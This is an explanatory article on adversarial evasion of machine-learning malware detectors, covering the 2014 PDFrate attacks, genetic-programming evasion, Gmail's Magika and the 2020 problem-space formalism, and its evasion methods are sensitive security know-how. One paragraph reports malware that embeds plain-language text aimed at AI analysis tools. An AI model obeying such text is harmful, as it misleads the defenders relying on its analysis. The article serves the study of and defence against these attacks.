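# Evading machine-learning malware detectors: the PDFrate study of 2014 and the problem-space study of 2020

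## How a malware detector sees a file, and why pixels are a poor model for it

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or encrypting a disk and demanding a ransom. It travels in ordinary files such as programs, phone apps and PDF documents. Antivirus products have long recognised it by signatures, which are fixed patterns that analysts copy from known samples. Signatures tend to miss new variants, so in recent decades vendors and researchers have also built detectors with machine learning. They give an algorithm many files labelled malicious or benign, and it learns a rule for telling the two apart.

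Attackers can fool such a rule. In 2014 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked PDFrate, a deployed detector of malicious PDF files. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) gave a formal account of attacks that must produce a working file, and tried one on Android apps. Both studies appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference on computer security. Most research on fooling classifiers has used images, where researchers rarely have to ask whether the altered object still works, as they must with malware.

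### From file to verdict

A classifier takes numbers as input, so a detector first needs a feature mapping, which turns each file into a fixed-length list of numbers called a feature vector. Each number in the vector is a feature. For example, a mapping that counts scripts, pages and fonts turns a one-page PDF invoice with two scripts and one font into the vector (2, 1, 1). The classifier receives only this vector, so it cannot distinguish the invoice from a very different PDF with the same counts. Real mappings keep more information. Some count about a hundred keywords in a PDF's internal structure, and a standard set for Windows programs has several thousand features.

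The classifier turns the vector into a score, and the detector compares that score with a threshold to reach a verdict. In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, every feature has a weight. Suppose training has produced weights of +1.5 for each script, −0.2 for each page and −0.4 for each font, with a constant of −0.5 (all invented numbers). The invoice scores 3.0 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.9, which is above a threshold of zero, so the verdict is "malicious". A lower threshold would catch more malware but also flag more innocent invoices, so whoever runs the detector has to decide how many false alarms to accept. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) write the condition for classifying a program P as malicious as f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, where φ is the feature mapping, f the classifier and τ the threshold.

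The problem space is the set of objects a detector has to classify, in this case all possible PDF files. The feature space is the set of vectors that the mapping turns those files into. An attacker has to deliver an actual file, but the classifier uses only the file's vector.

### Evasion, and what a gradient is for

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it, without changing the classifier. For the invoice, the attacker wants a score below zero.

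The gradient of the score gives the rate at which the score rises as each feature increases, so it shows which changes help the attacker. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, here (1.5, −0.2, −0.4). Removing a script would lower the score fastest, but the attacker needs the scripts if they carry the attack. Adding fonts is the next most effective change, and five more lower the score from 1.9 to −0.1, which flips the verdict. In a non-linear classifier, such as a neural network, the gradient differs from point to point, so a gradient-based attack takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recomputes the gradient and steps again.

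*Evasion Attacks Against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) turned this idea into a general method. Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote it a year before their PDFrate study. The method looks for the vector x with the lowest score g(x) within a set distance of the original vector x⁰. It does not stop once the score falls just below the threshold, because a defender could then catch the file by lowering the threshold slightly.

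In their main test, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs, each represented by its counts of about 100 keywords. They allowed the counts only to rise, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier. An attacker who could not inspect the target did only slightly worse by training a surrogate classifier, a stand-in for the target, on 100 files that the target had labelled. Neural networks were harder to evade at first because their score was almost flat far from the boundary between the classes, so the attack had no slope to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled the keyword counts towards those of benign files, the attack could lower the score.

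It is somewhat unclear who came first. Researchers had fooled linear spam filters by 2004, and the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) mentions early evasions of PDF detectors that relied on rules of thumb. It credits Biggio and colleagues with the first attack on such detectors to use optimisation. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), gives joint credit to Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group, which independently found the same weakness in image classifiers in 2013. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example" for an input built to make a classifier err, and most later research focused on image classifiers.

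The 2013 paper also used the same algorithm to alter an image of a handwritten "3", a grid of 784 grey pixels, until a classifier classified it as a "7". Pixel values could go up or down within their range, whereas keyword counts could only go up. This was the only constraint in the optimisation that came from the PDF format. According to the paper, building a PDF to match a chosen set of keyword counts is straightforward, but other feature mappings are harder to reverse.

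### What the pixel model takes for granted

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found the same "standard rules" in well over fifty papers on defending classifiers. Under these rules, the attacker receives an input x drawn at random from the data and may add a change δ whose size ‖δ‖ₚ is at most ε. The attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels x + δ.

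The expression ‖δ‖ₚ is an lₚ norm, a measure of the size of a change:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The choice of p determines which changes count as large. If an attacker brightens one pixel by 3 and another by 4, the l₁ norm is the total change, 7. The l₂ norm is the straight-line distance, 5. The l∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. Researchers also use "l₀" for the number of pixels changed, here 2, although it is not strictly a norm.

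These rules are a sensible start for pictures. An attacker can change one pixel without changing its neighbours, and any pixel values within the allowed range still form an image. The norm bound is a proxy for unchanged meaning, because if ε is small enough, a person sees the same picture as before and the correct label stays the same.

Changing one feature of a file tends to change others. In the invoice example, adding a page of text often adds a new font too, so two counts rise together. Proportions are even harder to change separately. Gimenez and colleagues point out that the share of one byte value in a program's text falls when someone adds text made of other bytes, even though nothing has been removed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that the features used by network intrusion detectors are also highly correlated and constrained.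 A gradient treats each feature as independent, so following it can lead to a combination of values that no real file has.

Validity is a harder obstacle. A slightly wrong pixel only leaves a speck in an image, but a slightly wrong instruction can crash a program. Pierazzi and colleagues note that work on software therefore replaces the norm bound with limits on individual features, some of which may only increase and some of which may not change. Choosing pixel values produces an image, but choosing a feature vector within these limits does not produce a program. Many programs may share that vector, or none may have it, and the mapping from programs to vectors provides no formula for finding one. This is the inverse feature-mapping problem, and much of the 2020 study's formal work deals with it.

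The rule about small changes fails for a different reason, and this failure helps the attacker. As Gimenez and colleagues observe, nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program to see whether it still resembles the original. The program only has to run and do its damage. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) argue that a sample with 1,000 altered bytes is as valid as one with ten if it is still malicious. Malware authors have long encrypted and rewritten their programs so that successive copies look very different. For software, a norm bound therefore forbids large edits that preserve the program's behaviour and permits tiny ones that destroy it.

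Nasr and colleagues still count changed bytes, because the count lets them compare defences and gauge how fragile a model is. It is useful for this even if the attacker doesn't care how many bytes change.

### A clean setting for studying classifiers

There is a respectable case for the pixel model, and Gilmer and colleagues, who are among its sharpest critics, make much of it themselves. The researchers who proposed the norm bound meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder ones. Testing a classifier on new inputs requires knowing their correct labels, and an image close enough to a labelled one can be assumed to share its label, so researchers can generate unlimited test cases without human judges. Images also suit gradient methods because pixel values are close to continuous. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both the critique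 and the original proposal, adds in a footnote that small-norm research is useful basic science when it helps explain how deep networks work, and may later matter for security.

Up to 2018, results under the standard rules were a poor guide to security. Defences that did well under those rules mostly did so by optimising directly for the norm bound, and the gain did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks under an l∞ limit of 0.3. When they ignored the limit and changed only the background, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero, though every digit remained legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier after a median of six tries, with no knowledge of the model.

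Even for images, lₚ norms are a poor measure of what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but for most images it is a large change in any lₚ norm. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that a malware author would start from a randomly chosen malicious file and limit the number of features that changed. They accepted that an imperfect detector can still be worth running if it relies on features that are hard for an attacker to alter.

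### What attackers actually do

If the standard rules are a poor model of real attackers, gradient-based attacks may be too. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore given low priority to defences against sophisticated attacks. Fabio Pierazzi co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 Android study, so the criticism comes from inside the field.

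Presenting the paper in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures and misuse, and found no incident involving gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. In NIST's account of the case, the number is 4,600, and the researchers identified 100 of those pages as adversarial. Most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training data. Attackers who tampered with images had cropped, masked or blurred them, and NIST reports no sign of optimisation.

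The likely explanation is that a real attacker picks the working method that takes the fewest resources, including expertise. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted the first solution and the winners submitted the last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

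This evidence is weaker than the claim in the paper's title, and the presentation ended with the admission "We cannot prove it (yet)". The uncertain cases are unlikely to include a good gradient attack, because the 2013 method aims for a score well past the threshold, and a page with such a score would not have been classed as uncertain. An incident database contains only the incidents that somebody noticed.

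Nasr and colleagues, working with Gmail's permission, have since shown that a gradient attack can succeed against a system in daily use. Gmail relies partly on Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, to send each attachment to the right specialised malware scanner. An attachment that Magika misidentifies can go to a scanner that is not designed to detect its kind of malware. Google had published the model, so the researchers could compute gradients on an exact copy. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and they got test samples past the entire pipeline. Google has since deployed a hardened version, against which even a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds only 20% of the time. The public weights made the original attack easier, as did the fact that Magika reads raw bytes, which left hardly any feature mapping to reverse. In that respect Magika is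 closer to an image classifier than to a detector that counts keywords.

In the newest evidence, criminals are again using simple tricks. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples that the security group Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Each contains plain-language text aimed at AI analysis tools. The target is a language model that reads text extracted from a file, rather than a classifier with a score and a threshold. In the earliest family, the text had no effect on how the program ran, and at least four other actors copied it word for word into their own scripts. The best techniques swayed the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Because the text has to be readable, defenders can search for it. Talos looked specifically for such text, so the number of samples doesn't indicate how common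 the practice is. The samples do show that attackers are targeting the model itself, with a method that requires only a few lines of writing and no knowledge of the model's gradients.

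## The 2014 attack on PDFrate

Biggio and colleagues ran their 2013 attack on lists of keyword counts, without building matching PDFs. A year later, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov built PDFs and submitted them to PDFrate, a public online detector whose trained model they could not inspect.

### How PDFrate works

Charles Smutz and Angelos Stavrou of George Mason University published PDFrate in 2012. Anyone could upload a PDF to its website and receive a score for how likely the file was to be malicious. PDFrate calculates the score from 202 features, including the file's size, the number of fonts, pages and scripts, the length of the author's name, and the positions of certain keywords. It extracts these features by searching the raw bytes for patterns of text, rather than parsing the file to work out its structure as a program like Adobe Reader must.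 This makes PDFrate fast and simple, but it misses anything inside the compressed parts of a file.

PDFrate's classifier is a random forest, a collection of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree classifies a file as "malicious" or "benign" using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the file has more than two fonts. The trees differ because each is trained on its own random sample of the training files, and the training algorithm considers only 43 randomly chosen features for each question. The score is the share of trees that classify the file as "malicious". Smutz and Stavrou specified no threshold, but 50% is the natural dividing line.

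The website offered several versions of the classifier. Šrndić and Laskov attacked the one trained on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files from Contagio, a public malware collection, because they could get the same files.

### What the attacker knows

A classifier has three components that an attacker might know: the features, the training data, and the learning algorithm with its settings. Šrndić and Laskov tested four scenarios, and the attacker knows the features in all of them. The attacker may also know the training data, the algorithm, or both. They left out attackers who do not know the features because they knew of no technique for that case.

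The public documentation described only 135 of PDFrate's 202 features, and Šrndić and Laskov wrote their own code to compute those. For an attacker without the training data, they collected a substitute set of the same size, with malicious files from the scanning service VirusTotal and benign files from web searches. An attacker who knows the algorithm trains a random forest with PDFrate's settings, and one who doesn't trains a support vector machine. In both cases, the attacker experiments on this surrogate classifier and submits only the finished files to PDFrate.

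The attacker also needs a way to change features without breaking the malware. PDFrate and PDF readers interpreted the same file differently, so some added content affected PDFrate's features but had no effect in a reader. By adding such content, Šrndić and Laskov could change 68 features, a third of the total, without altering the malicious part of the file. They could raise or lower 35 of these features and only raise the other 33.

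To check that the files still worked, the researchers ran each one through Wepawet, an online malware analyser, before and after changing it. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, later pointed out that Wepawet detects malicious content without confirming that it runs in a real PDF reader. This weakness matters less here than it would for deeper edits, because PDF readers skip the added content.

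### Two ways to choose the changes

A mimicry attack makes a malicious file's features resemble those of a chosen benign file. Šrndić and Laskov copied as many of the benign file's feature values as they could, all at once, then built a PDF to match. They did this with 30 benign files for each malicious one, scored the 30 results on the surrogate, and submitted only the lowest-scoring one.

The other attack was the gradient-based method of 2013, including the part that pulls malicious files towards benign ones. This method cannot run on a random forest because the forest's score jumps when a feature crosses one of the trees' thresholds and is flat in between, which leaves no gradient to follow. Šrndić and Laskov therefore ran the attack on support vector machines and submitted the resulting files to PDFrate. They expected this to work because different learning methods pick up many of the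 same statistical patterns.

A random forest can be evaded even though it has no gradient. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) used integer programming, which needs no gradient, to find the smallest change to an input that fools a collection of trees. It found random forests highly vulnerable on a digit-recognition task.

### From a chosen vector to a real file

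Both attacks choose a feature vector first and build the file afterwards, and the file rarely matches the vector exactly. Šrndić and Laskov show this with one malicious PDF and the gradient-based attack:

| Feature | Original file | Vector the attack chose | File it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size (bytes) | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Length of author field | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Fonts | 0 | 86 | 86 |
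| JavaScript keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total image pixels | 0 | 0 | 813,898 |
| Position of first form keyword (share of file) | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

The gradient-based attack treated file size like any other number, although a file's size can't be negative. Lowering the size lowered the surrogate's score, but in practice the file could only grow because the attack worked by adding content.

The chosen vector had contradictory values for the author field. It specified a length of 0 for the author's name, but its counts for each kind of character were two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters, which add up to 11. The keyword stayed about 192 bytes from the start of the file, but the file was now almost ten times as long, so the keyword's relative position fell by the same factor.

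Šrndić and Laskov applied the changes one feature at a time, without trying to work out all these dependencies in advance. They skipped the impossible changes and hoped that the result would be close enough. Across their attacks, almost as many features changed indirectly as directly. The 2020 study later called such unintended changes side-effect features and included them in its formal account.

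### How far the scores fell

The test used 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, which should have made them especially hard to disguise. Before the attack, 97 of them scored 100%. Afterwards, the median score was between 28% and 42%, depending on the scenario and the attack. At least three-quarters of the files scored below 50% in every case except mimicry by an attacker who knew only the features.

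Lowering the threshold enough to catch the best-informed attacker's mimicry files would have caused false alarms on about 7% of benign files.

Extra knowledge helped less than Šrndić and Laskov had expected. With knowledge of the features alone, the gradient-based attack lowered the median to 34%. The best result, from mimicry with knowledge of all three components, was only six points lower. Mimicry gained more from the extra knowledge, which lowered its median from 42% to 28%.

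Having the true training data did make the surrogate's scores a reliable forecast of PDFrate's. An attacker who submits only finished files has to rely on that forecast. With the right algorithm but substitute data, the surrogate forest gave the mimicry files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. With the true training data, the surrogate's median was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%.

The likely reason is that the attack keeps whichever of the 30 candidates scores lowest on the local model. A model trained on different files makes different mistakes, so this selection favours candidates that exploit mistakes PDFrate doesn't make. The substitute data were a poor match, since a support vector machine trained on them classified only 61% of the Contagio files correctly. A forest trained on the true data makes nearly the same mistakes as PDFrate, so its forecast is accurate.

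More surprisingly, the forecast still held when the local copy lacked 67 of PDFrate's features. Smutz and Stavrou (2015), who had access to the source code, found in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis* that most of the missing features described rare structures and that none was among the 20 most important. PDFrate's accuracy had also stopped improving at about 130 features, so keeping the rest secret gave little protection.

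### Training on an expected attack

Smutz and Stavrou had considered evasion when they designed PDFrate. They imagined an attacker who knows the average and spread of the six most important features among benign files and gives those features random values from the same range. In their 2012 tests, this noise attack badly reduced the detector's accuracy. They then used an early form of adversarial training, altering some of the malicious training examples in the same way, and the retrained classifier detected the attack.

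Smutz and Stavrou had tested their noise attack in feature space, changing feature vectors rather than PDF files. Šrndić and Laskov repeated the attack with the ten features that ranked highest in their own copy of PDFrate, and on vectors it worked about as well as Smutz and Stavrou had reported. It failed when they built real files. They could modify only five of the ten features, and changing more than one or two caused so many unintended changes that the attack lost its effect. The attack in the original test was therefore hardly possible with real files.

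Šrndić and Laskov then tested the defence. A classifier trained on the noise attack resisted that attack but not their mimicry attack, which reduced its accuracy to below 10%. When they trained it on mimicry examples instead, it resisted mimicry. The defence worked when the defender had guessed the attack correctly, but the researchers considered a correct guess unrealistic in practice. They trained on one kind of attack at a time, so the experiment does not show how well training on a broader mixture would work.

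### One detector, and a visible trick

PDFrate was an unusually convenient target because it was a research system with published features and its operators did not retrain it regularly. Šrndić and Laskov acknowledged that better-known detectors use features that are secret or harder to control, and that their exact results might not carry over. They kept the sample to 100 files to avoid burdening the website. They admitted that their edits were trivial to detect for anyone who knew what to look for.

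Xu and colleagues describe the 2014 attack as exploiting an implementation flaw in how PDFrate extracted features. A detector that read files as PDF readers do would not have this flaw. Šrndić and Laskov saw the deeper problem in the features themselves. PDFrate's designers had picked properties that are easy to compute and tend to accompany malware, and an attacker can study and change them. Whether Šrndić and Laskov were right depended on whether an attack could succeed without exploiting the extraction flaw.

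### The reply from PDFrate's authors

In *When a Tree Falls*, first presented in February 2016, Smutz and Stavrou (2017) accepted the results but argued that the attacks were weaker than they looked. A normal benign file gets very few "malicious" votes from the classifier's trees, but most of the disguised files got between a quarter and a half, which is rare for an ordinary file, whether benign or malicious. The votes are more divided on files that don't resemble the training data.

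They measured agreement as A = 2 × |v − 0.5|, where v is the share of trees voting "malicious". Agreement is 1 when the vote is unanimous and 0 when it is evenly split. If it falls below 0.5, which happens when the score is between 25% and 75%, the detector returns "uncertain" and somebody takes a closer look. They repeated the 2014 attacks with the same 100 files and got these scores:

| Attacker knows | Attack | 25% or less ("benign") | 25% to 50% | Above 50% |
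|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Mimicry | 2 | 70 | 28 |
| Features | Gradient | 7 | 92 | 1 |
| Features, algorithm | Mimicry | 7 | 78 | 15 |
| Features, training data | Mimicry | 10 | 64 | 26 |
| Features, training data | Gradient | 4 | 95 | 1 |
| All three | Mimicry | 33 | 62 | 5 |

With a threshold of 50%, the gradient-based attack gets 99 of 100 files past the detector when the attacker knows only the features, so more knowledge can add at most one file. Under the stricter rule, an attacker who knows everything succeeds with 33 files, and no other attacker succeeds with more than 10. The 2014 finding that extra knowledge adds little therefore depends partly on how strict the defender's rule is.

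Files marked "uncertain" create extra work. Among roughly 100,000 PDFs from a real network, the Contagio version of PDFrate returned "uncertain" for 1,611 benign files and 19 malicious ones. Adding 200 labelled files from the same network to the training data reduced the number of uncertain benign files to 209.

Šrndić (2017), in *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files*, judged the method relatively effective except against the best-informed attacker. He expected the number of uncertain benign files to rise over time, as new software produces PDFs unlike those in the training data. The 2015 report has some evidence on this from a version of PDFrate with a much larger training set. Over the year after its last retraining, that version returned "uncertain" for 160 of 6,000 benign files from VirusTotal (2.7%). It did so for under 0.5% of the network files. However, the two collections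 differ in more than age, and accuracy did not drop steeply during the year.

Disagreement among the trees does not help detect an attack that the features miss entirely. In a separate study, Davide Maiorca and colleagues had hidden malicious content inside benign PDFs, and the Contagio version of PDFrate still classified 67% of those files as benign. In the most successful variant, the malicious part was in compressed data that PDFrate does not read. When that part was extracted, PDFrate gave it a score of 97.6%.

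Smutz and Stavrou also did not test the new rule against an attacker who knew about it. The files they used came from attacks designed before the rule existed. An attacker aware of the rule could keep altering a file until its score on a surrogate fell well below 25%.

### Evasion without the parsing trick

Xu and colleagues showed that an attack could succeed without exploiting the flaw in PDFrate's feature extraction. They used genetic programming, which searches by random variation and selection. Their program made random changes to the structure of a malicious PDF, using material from benign ones. It then opened each variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, to check whether the variant still contacted the same internet addresses. The program discarded variants that did not, kept those that the detector scored as least malicious, and changed them again. It needed the detector's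 scores but no details of its features or model.

Xu and colleagues started from 500 malicious files and found evasive variants of every one. The search took less than six days on one desktop computer, or about 16 minutes per file. They attacked the copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov had released, to avoid flooding the live website. They had the same success against Hidost, a detector that Šrndić and Laskov had designed to resist evasion. When Šrndić and Laskov had tested Hidost themselves, the strongest mimicry attack they could conceive raised the number of missed files from 28 to only 30 out of 5,000.

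One variant shows why PDFrate failed. Extra pages lowered the file's score from 99.8% to 43%, and the feature that contributed most to the drop was the number of fonts, which rose from 0 to 70. Malicious PDFs in the training data rarely contained fonts because their authors had not bothered to include text. The forest had learned a habit of malware authors that has nothing to do with how the malware works. This supports the view that the features were the deeper problem.

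The perfect success rate applies only to the 500 files that remained from an initial 10,980. Xu and colleagues lost most of the others because the sandbox detected no network activity. Šrndić objected that the 500 files exploited only two vulnerabilities in a single version of Adobe's reader, and that the Hidost model performed poorly on the data even before the attack. Hidost had detected only 502 of the 1,384 files tested on it during selection. Xu and colleagues had already argued that most of the losses came from their test environment and would not hinder a real attacker, who can check the behaviour of their own malware. They conceded that hiding the scores might make their search infeasible.

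Their search also stopped as soon as a variant scored below 50%. The example that scored 43% would have counted as "uncertain" under Smutz and Stavrou's rule, and many of the others might have too. Neither team tested its method against the other's.

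## What an attack on real objects must satisfy

Šrndić and Laskov chose a target vector and then built the PDF that came closest to it. Xu and colleagues worked without a target, editing files at random until one evaded detection. Other researchers attacked Android apps, Windows programs and JavaScript, but each defined success differently, which made the results hard to compare. In 2020 Pierazzi and colleagues wrote down one set of conditions that covers all of these attacks.

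### Two versions of the attacker's problem

Their account begins with the attack on numbers alone. An object z, such as a PDF, has the feature vector x = φ(z), and the attacker wants the classifier to assign it to a target class t, here "benign". The attack objective is

f(x) = (best score of any other class) − (score of class t).

The classifier picks the target class when f(x) is below zero. With only two classes, f works like a malice score with its threshold at zero. The feature-space problem is then:

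minimise f(x + δ) over all changes δ that satisfy Ω.

Ω stands for the permitted changes to the feature values. It is usually a norm bound for images and a set of limits on individual features for software.

In the problem-space version, the attacker searches over edits to the object. A transformation adds, removes or modifies part of an object, and **T** is a sequence of transformations:

minimise f(φ(**T**(z))) over all available sequences **T** for which **T**(z) satisfies Γ.

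Γ stands for the requirements on the altered object itself.

The two problems would be the same if the attacker could reverse φ, turning a vector back into a file. This is usually impossible for software, an obstacle called the inverse feature-mapping problem. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors that monitor a program's behaviour, describes the same obstacle. The internal features of a neural network that classifies images are not reversible either, but they are differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel affects them and use this gradient to decide how to change the pixels. A mapping that checks an app for certain permissions is neither reversible nor differentiable. This is the hardest case, and the one the 2020 study assumes.

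### The four constraints

Γ has four parts. The first, available transformations, is the set of edits the attacker can make automatically. In an image, for example, an attacker can set a pixel to any whole number from 0 to 255. Xu and colleagues could add and remove elements of a PDF's structure, whereas the 2020 attack on Android apps only adds code.

Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this constraint as a set of tests that must give the same result for both objects. The sandbox check that Xu and colleagues ran on each PDF is one such test. A broken file can pass a weak set of tests, as later re-tests of the Android attack showed.

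The altered object must also be plausible, that is, it must look genuine to a person who inspects it. Researchers again check this with tests, usually manual ones. The standard can be low. Xu and colleagues required only that a reader could still open their altered PDFs. Erwin Quiring and colleagues, who disguised the authorship of source code, went further and asked developers whether the altered code looked as if a person had written it.

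The last constraint is robustness to preprocessing, which means that the attacker's changes must survive if a defender cleans up the file before classifying it. Formally, A(**T**(z)) = **T**(z) for every clean-up operation A that the attacker expects. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues had disguised Android malware by adding lines to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender can remove this disguise by finding and deleting permissions that the code never uses. The extended version of the 2020 paper (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) replaced this constraint with "absent artifacts", a name that emphasizes the traces an edit leaves behind.

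### Side-effect features

Meeting these constraints usually changes more of the object than the attacker planned. An app that calls a new function needs valid inputs for the call and the code the function depends on, and each of these may count as a feature. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the altered object has the vector x + δ + η. An early example is from the 2014 study, where a keyword in a PDF shifted position as the file grew.

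Code added to change one feature can also change others, and a small linear detector shows how much these side effects can matter. Suppose the detector checks an app for five features, adds up the weights of those present and classifies the app as malicious if the total is above 0. The weights are +2.0 for A, −1.5 for B, −1.0 for C, −0.6 for D and +0.8 for E. The malware has only feature A, which the attacker cannot remove because the attack depends on it. The only code the attacker has for adding B also adds E.

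| Features the attacker adds | Planned score | Actual score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.0 | +2.0 | Malicious |
| B and C | −0.5 | +0.3 | Malicious |
| B, C and D | −1.1 | −0.3 | Benign |

In theory, B and C are enough to evade the detector. In the real app, E adds 0.8 to the score, so the detector flags the app. Adding D as well lowers the score to −0.3, and the app passes, but by a much smaller margin than the planned score of −1.1 would have given.

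Side effects can also lower a score, since they are unrelated to the gradient. But they can't improve on the best possible plan, because a plan that aims for the lowest score already adds every feature that Ω permits and that would lower the score. An attacker who stops just below the threshold can't tell in advance whether side effects will help or hurt. Attackers therefore have a second reason to aim well past the threshold, besides the risk that the defender will move it.

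Researchers disagree about how well an attacker can predict side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues thought that calculating the exact effect beforehand was generally infeasible, partly because the same addition can have different side effects in different programs. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, report that it is often feasible. They list every feature that an edit adds or removes and judge the edit by its total effect. In the example, the total for B's code is −1.5 + 0.8 = −0.7, so C is the best single addition even though B has the larger weight. They tested the idea on DREBIN, an Android detector that records which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains, and could compile the list with simple text matching.

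The disagreement is partly about the size of the edits. Scano and colleagues insert or hide single components, and if an unexpected side effect appears, they apply edits one at a time and discard those that don't help. The 2020 attack transplants whole blocks of code from other apps, and the dependencies of those blocks are much harder to list in advance.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

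Pierazzi and colleagues proved two theorems relating problem-space and feature-space attacks. The first is that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints Ω that Γ induces. If some sequence of edits produces a working file that the detector passes, those edits have changed the feature vector by some δ. Ω permits this δ because it permits every change that a valid edit can cause. Since x + δ also scores below zero, δ is a successful feature-space attack.

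An attack that works on feature vectors may not work on real files. Smutz and Stavrou's noise attack worked on vectors, but it lost its effect when Šrndić and Laskov built real PDFs to carry it out.

A defender can use the theorem to rule attacks out, because if no change to the numbers that Ω permits evades the detector, no edited file will either. This holds only if Ω permits every change that edits can make. Suppose the defender of the five-feature detector assumes that attackers change only one feature. The best single change, adding B, leaves the score at +0.5, so the detector looks safe, even though the app with four new features evades it.

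The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. A problem-space attack exists if a feature-space attack exists and, in addition, the attacker can realise every permitted change to the features:

for every δ that satisfies Ω, there is a valid sequence **T** with φ(**T**(z)) = x + δ.

In the proof, a hypothetical attacker can change any one feature by any amount without changing the others. Given a successful δ, this attacker changes the features one by one until the object's feature vector is x + δ.

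When the features are pixels, the condition roughly holds, because an attacker can set each pixel independently. The match is inexact because an optimiser may produce a brightness of 117.4, while pixels take whole numbers. The condition holds less well if the image has to exist physically. Researchers who printed patterned glasses frames to fool face recognition could use only colours that a printer can produce.

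The condition fails for PDFs. The gradient-based attack of 2014 produced a feature vector with a negative file size. A better Ω would have ruled that out, but the features would still have depended on one another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, point out that inserting pages from a benign document raises PDFrate's page count and changes many of its other counts. To build every such dependency into Ω, the attacker would need a formula that specifies which feature vectors real files can have, and nobody has one.

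Attacks succeed even when this condition fails. The condition requires every permitted vector to be reachable, but an attacker needs only one reachable vector below the threshold. In the five-feature example, the attacker cannot build an app that has A, B and C without E, so the condition fails, but the attack still works with D.

Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two main strategies for the attacker's search. A gradient-driven search works out which features should change, then looks for edits that come close to producing those changes, as in the 2014 study. It can be limited to features the attacker knows how to control. A problem-driven search, such as the genetic programming of Xu and colleagues, starts with edits to the object and uses the scores to learn which ones help, so it never needs to turn a vector into a file. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of learned evasion strategies, describes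 an approach between the two, in which the attacker uses pieces of real code whose effects on the features are already known. None of these methods is certain to work, and Rullo (2026) argues in *Phantomware* that generating malware this way cannot guarantee even one successful variant.

### Which constraints are required

Scano and colleagues, including Battista Biggio of the 2013 study, accept the first two constraints but do not consider the others strict requirements. They argue that no machine-learning malware detector yet performs the preprocessing that attacks are supposed to survive. Code that never runs is difficult to find, and a defender who deletes the wrong part breaks a legitimate app.

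Scano and colleagues object to requiring plausibility because deceiving a detector and deceiving an analyst are separate goals, and an attacker may need only the first. They cite Gilmer and colleagues, who had found no compelling case in which changes to an image needed to be imperceptible. They also note that nobody has tested the claim of plausibility on people. Pierazzi and colleagues inferred plausibility from their method, which transplanted code from genuine apps. But they hid that code behind conditions designed to be hard to analyse, which Scano and colleagues regard as a form of obfuscation.

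The 2020 paper argues that attacks should be robust to preprocessing so that they last longer. Features that a simple clean-up would remove tend to be the first to change when a vendor improves a detector, so an attack that relies on them may soon stop working. By looking for them, a defender also learns which features are weak. The paper argues for plausibility because someone may inspect the file, and some detectors do call for inspection. Under Smutz and Stavrou's rule, a person takes a closer look at any file on which the detector's trees disagree. Pierazzi and colleagues add that antivirus companies often flag a file simply because its code is obfuscated. Scano and colleagues nevertheless used partly obfuscated apps, which roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners.

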